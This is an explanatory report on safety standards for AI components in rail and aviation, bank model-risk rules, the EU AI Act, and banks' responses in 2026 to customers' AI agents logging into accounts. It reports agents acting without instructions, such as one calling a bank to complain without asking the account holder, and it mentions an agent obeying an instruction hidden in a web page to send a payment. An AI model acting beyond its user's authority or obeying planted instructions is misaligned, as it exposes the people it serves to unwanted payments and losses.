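The National Academies name IEC 62425, which the International Electrotechnical Commission reissued in 2025, as the functional safety standard for railway signalling. Like its European counterpart, EN 50129, it centres on a safety case, one part of which refers to the safety cases of related systems. The platform component's developers could cite the interlocking's safety case there if they meet its conditions.

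EN 50716, the rail software standard, still advises against machine learning at every safety integrity level, and its amendment is not due until 2027. This has little direct effect on a component that only proposes platforms, because the interlocking performs the safety functions.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, helps developers decide how much a component's position matters. It distinguishes AI that performs part of a safety function, AI that can only affect one indirectly, and AI that is too well separated to affect one. The platform component probably belongs in the second group because of the red signals. The report also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. It contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

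Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, guidance and worked examples in three parts, but it was still a draft in 2025. ARP6983, the aviation document from the SAE and EUROCAE committees whose members disagreed about failure probabilities, was also still a draft that year. EUROCAE will issue it as ED-324. Its first edition concentrates on models that developers train by supervised learning and then freeze, so it would suit a frozen network that reads taxiway signs but leave out one that keeps learning in service. A buyer whose supplier claims to follow either document should ask which edition the supplier used and whether it is a draft.

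### Gaps that the National Academies identify

The existing standards expect developers to verify a component against a written specification, but a learned component has none. The National Academies explain that its training data serves as the specification instead, and that this data can never include every possible input. Developers therefore have to assume that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs.

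This assumption is reasonable for a speed forecast but poor for platform assignments. If the right answer is platform 4 for a train at 08:14 and platform 6 for one at 08:18, it doesn't follow that a train at 08:16 should use platform 5. The assumption is even worse for account numbers, since a number halfway between two suppliers' accounts belongs to neither supplier.

The available methods of mathematical proof can certify that a model resists certain small changes to an image, but they do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. Researchers have not raised accuracy much above 70% on one well-established test of resistance to deliberately altered images.

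An AI component can pass its tests by relying on patterns that don't hold in use. The National Academies describe a system that learned to tell bears from dogs by whether there was snow in the background. An invoice reader could likewise identify a supplier by the position of its logo and fail when another company uses the same template. A scheduling policy trained in simulation may depend on passengers boarding on time because the simulated ones always do.

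The last gap is that retraining a model for new situations, as the National Academies recommend, conflicts with functional safety practice, where developers are expected to document every change and show that the requirements still hold. A safety case tied to one version of a model loses part of its evidence at every update. The National Academies expect monitoring during operation and measures of uncertainty to become more important.

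### Financial supervision

Bank supervisors ask for something close to a safety case when they review model risk, the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model. The American approach dates from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued in 2011. The regulators asked banks to show that a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its outputs with what happened. People independent of the developers had to do the checking.

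In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, SR 26-2, and left generative and agentic AI outside its scope because the technology was changing quickly. The new guidance therefore covers a classifier that scores payments for fraud but may not cover a language model that reads invoices. The bank still has to manage the language model's risk, but with less detailed advice.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the harm from a model's weaknesses. It also expects a named senior manager to take overall responsibility. That would make it harder for the technology and payments departments at the hypothetical bank to each avoid responsibility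 for the 190 losses a year.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers a bank's computer systems, including those it rents. The bank has to test them, keep a register of its suppliers and plan how it would leave any supplier that supports a critical function. It must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it. These rules work well for an outage, or for a model that a supplier suddenly withdraws. But five misrouted payments a day would probably never count as a major incident, and DORA sets no permitted error rate, so the bank has to find and limit such errors itself.

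### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and meet suitable standards of accuracy. Few of the AI components in railways, freight and payments count as high-risk.

The AI Act applies to rail indirectly. AI used as a safety component of a railway product falls under EU railway law, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not rail. A component that only proposes platforms, while an interlocking prevents unsafe train movements, would probably not count as a safety component anyway.

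In banking, the Act classes assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts fraud detection from that category. Its list of high-risk uses does not include preparing payments or filling in shipment records. The employment rules could still apply to a freight company if its component assigns jobs to drivers based on their behaviour or personal traits.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on the 27th and postponed the deadlines. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

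### Customers' own agents

All these rules assume that the bank chose the component, but some customers choose their own agents. Mills (2026) reported on 22 October, in an exclusive for the news site Axios, that major American banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had shared a username and password, which most banks forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any "rogue" agents on its platforms.

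The evidence that agents acted on their own is weaker than the evidence that they logged in. Mills also reports that many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity follows the customer's wishes. A bank sees the login and the request, but not the customer's instructions to the agent. In a follow-up, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills described an agent that called a bank to complain without asking the account holder. She added that the agents were not hacking accounts or emptying them. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* acknowledges that the reports do not establish any financial losses.

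The scale also seems small. Charles Schwab's chief executive said his firm blocked "tens and twenties" of attempts a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Realtid's Swedish report *Bankerna* cites a Forrester analyst who told Wired that most people don't know what an agent is. But the number could grow quickly. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) traces the banks' reaction to the launch of Meta's personal assistant, Muse, a few weeks earlier.

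The banks responded in different ways:

| Institution | Agents that log in as the customer | What it offers or plans instead |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not allowed | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Citi | Not allowed | Limited read-only data through some such services |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Connections that show balances but cannot move money |
| Bank of America | Restricted | Rules on who is liable, with a person approving outgoing money |
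| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's risk | Read-only data sharing |

Read-only access lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. The agent therefore can't misroute a payment, though it can still misread a balance and give bad advice. Bank of America intends to keep its restriction while it works out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises, according to Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

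### Terms that make the customer pay

Several banks also rewrote their contracts. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), the customer is solely responsible for an outside agent's instructions. The bank treats them as authorised "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with" what the customer asked for, and accepts no duty to investigate. If a customer tells an agent to pay a £50 bill and it sends £5,000, the payment still counts as authorised by the customer. The agreement already made customers bear the loss when they supply a wrong account number.

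TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi's customers are also responsible if somebody hacks the agent, but face no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools. JPMorgan's new agreement also makes customers responsible for an agent's mistakes. Reports differ on when it took effect. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* gives 27 October 2026, while the National Law Review gives 1 January 2027.

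From 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat a tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). Realtid reports that customers who withdraw an agent's access must keep proof and show it on request, and that they remain liable until the bank has been told. A spokesperson explained that customers can withdraw access outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove that an agent had been told to stop but carried on.

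Part of this is an old rule applied to AI agents. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated payments by a customer's human delegate as authorised, even if the customer did not want them. But each delegate needed a separate username and password, and the bank offered tools to limit what some delegates could do. An AI agent with the customer's own password has the customer's full permissions and leaves no separate record, so the customer takes on a similar liability with much less control.

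### What consumer law allows

Regulation E, the US federal rules on electronic transfers, limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, and no contract can take this protection away. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Carelessness by the consumer does not increase their liability.

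An important exception is that if a consumer gives somebody the means of access to an account, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this even to a relative or colleague who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. If courts treat an AI agent in the same way, a customer who shares a password with one would probably bear the loss from a misrouted payment even without the banks' new terms. They may not, because the exception refers to a "person" and software isn't one. A customer's lawyer could also argue that the password went to the agent's maker, which never had authority to make that payment.

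The CFPB treats hacking differently. In one of its examples, a consumer shares account details with a company, and a fraudster steals them from the company's computers and uses them to send money. That transfer counts as unauthorised. So if somebody steals a password from an agent's maker, a contract term that makes the customer bear the loss looks unenforceable for a transfer that Regulation E covers. The hardest case is when a fraudster hides an instruction in a web page and the customer's agent obeys it, because nobody stole the password but the customer didn't want the payment.

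Wells Fargo's demand for proof may also conflict with a bank's duty to begin investigating promptly after a customer reports an error, without waiting for the customer to send more information. The bank could ask for proof during the investigation but not refuse to start without it.

These protections cover accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so a freight company whose agent pays the wrong supplier can't rely on them. Regulation E also excludes most domestic wire transfers. The CFPB's answers on these points date from 2021, before customers had agents of this kind. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect the agents to test the limits of consumer law and perhaps lead to litigation.

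### The argument over open access

The technology investor David Sacks made the best-known case for letting AI agents access bank accounts. He argued that customers who share a password with their own agent may break the bank's terms, but that this is nothing like a cyberattack. The Blaze (2026) quotes him as saying that banks should support agents that users direct, and that read-only access is a sensible first step. He pointed to American Express, which has an approved connection to Muse that lets customers grant, limit and withdraw access. He also called full access with the customer's password a different category of risk, so his position is closer to the banks' than the public argument suggests.

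Supporters of open access can also point to the banks' financial interest in blocking agents. Blocking every agent protects customers from mistakes, but it also helps a bank keep deposits on which it pays little interest. The National Law Review cites a warning from the economist Torsten Slok that agents could move money out of current accounts that pay about 0.1% into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 would then earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. One estimate puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year.

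The banks' security argument doesn't depend on that motive. An agent with a customer's password defeats the checks meant to show that a person is present, and criminals already send out fake agents to collect passwords. Bank of America's preference for human approval makes sense for unusual payments, but requiring it for routine ones would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

A separate login for each agent would address most security concerns. The bank could then limit the agent to confirmed payees, cap its daily total, record its actions separately and shut it off without locking out the customer. Regulators have not decided whether banks must offer this kind of access. A 2024 CFPB rule would have required banks to share account data this way, but a court blocked its enforcement. The bureau sent a revised proposal for government review in August 2026. Open questions include who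 may represent a customer and whether banks may charge for access.

Putting the loss on customers doesn't reduce the number of wrong payments. It lowers the losses in the bank's own accounts, so an auditor who looked only at those would wrongly see an improvement. It also gives the bank less reason to build the caps and confirmations that customers can't build for themselves. But if the bank bore every loss, customers and the companies that make agents would have less reason to be careful. A more workable division would hold customers responsible for payments within the limits they set, and hold the bank or the agent's maker responsible when a control it promised fails.
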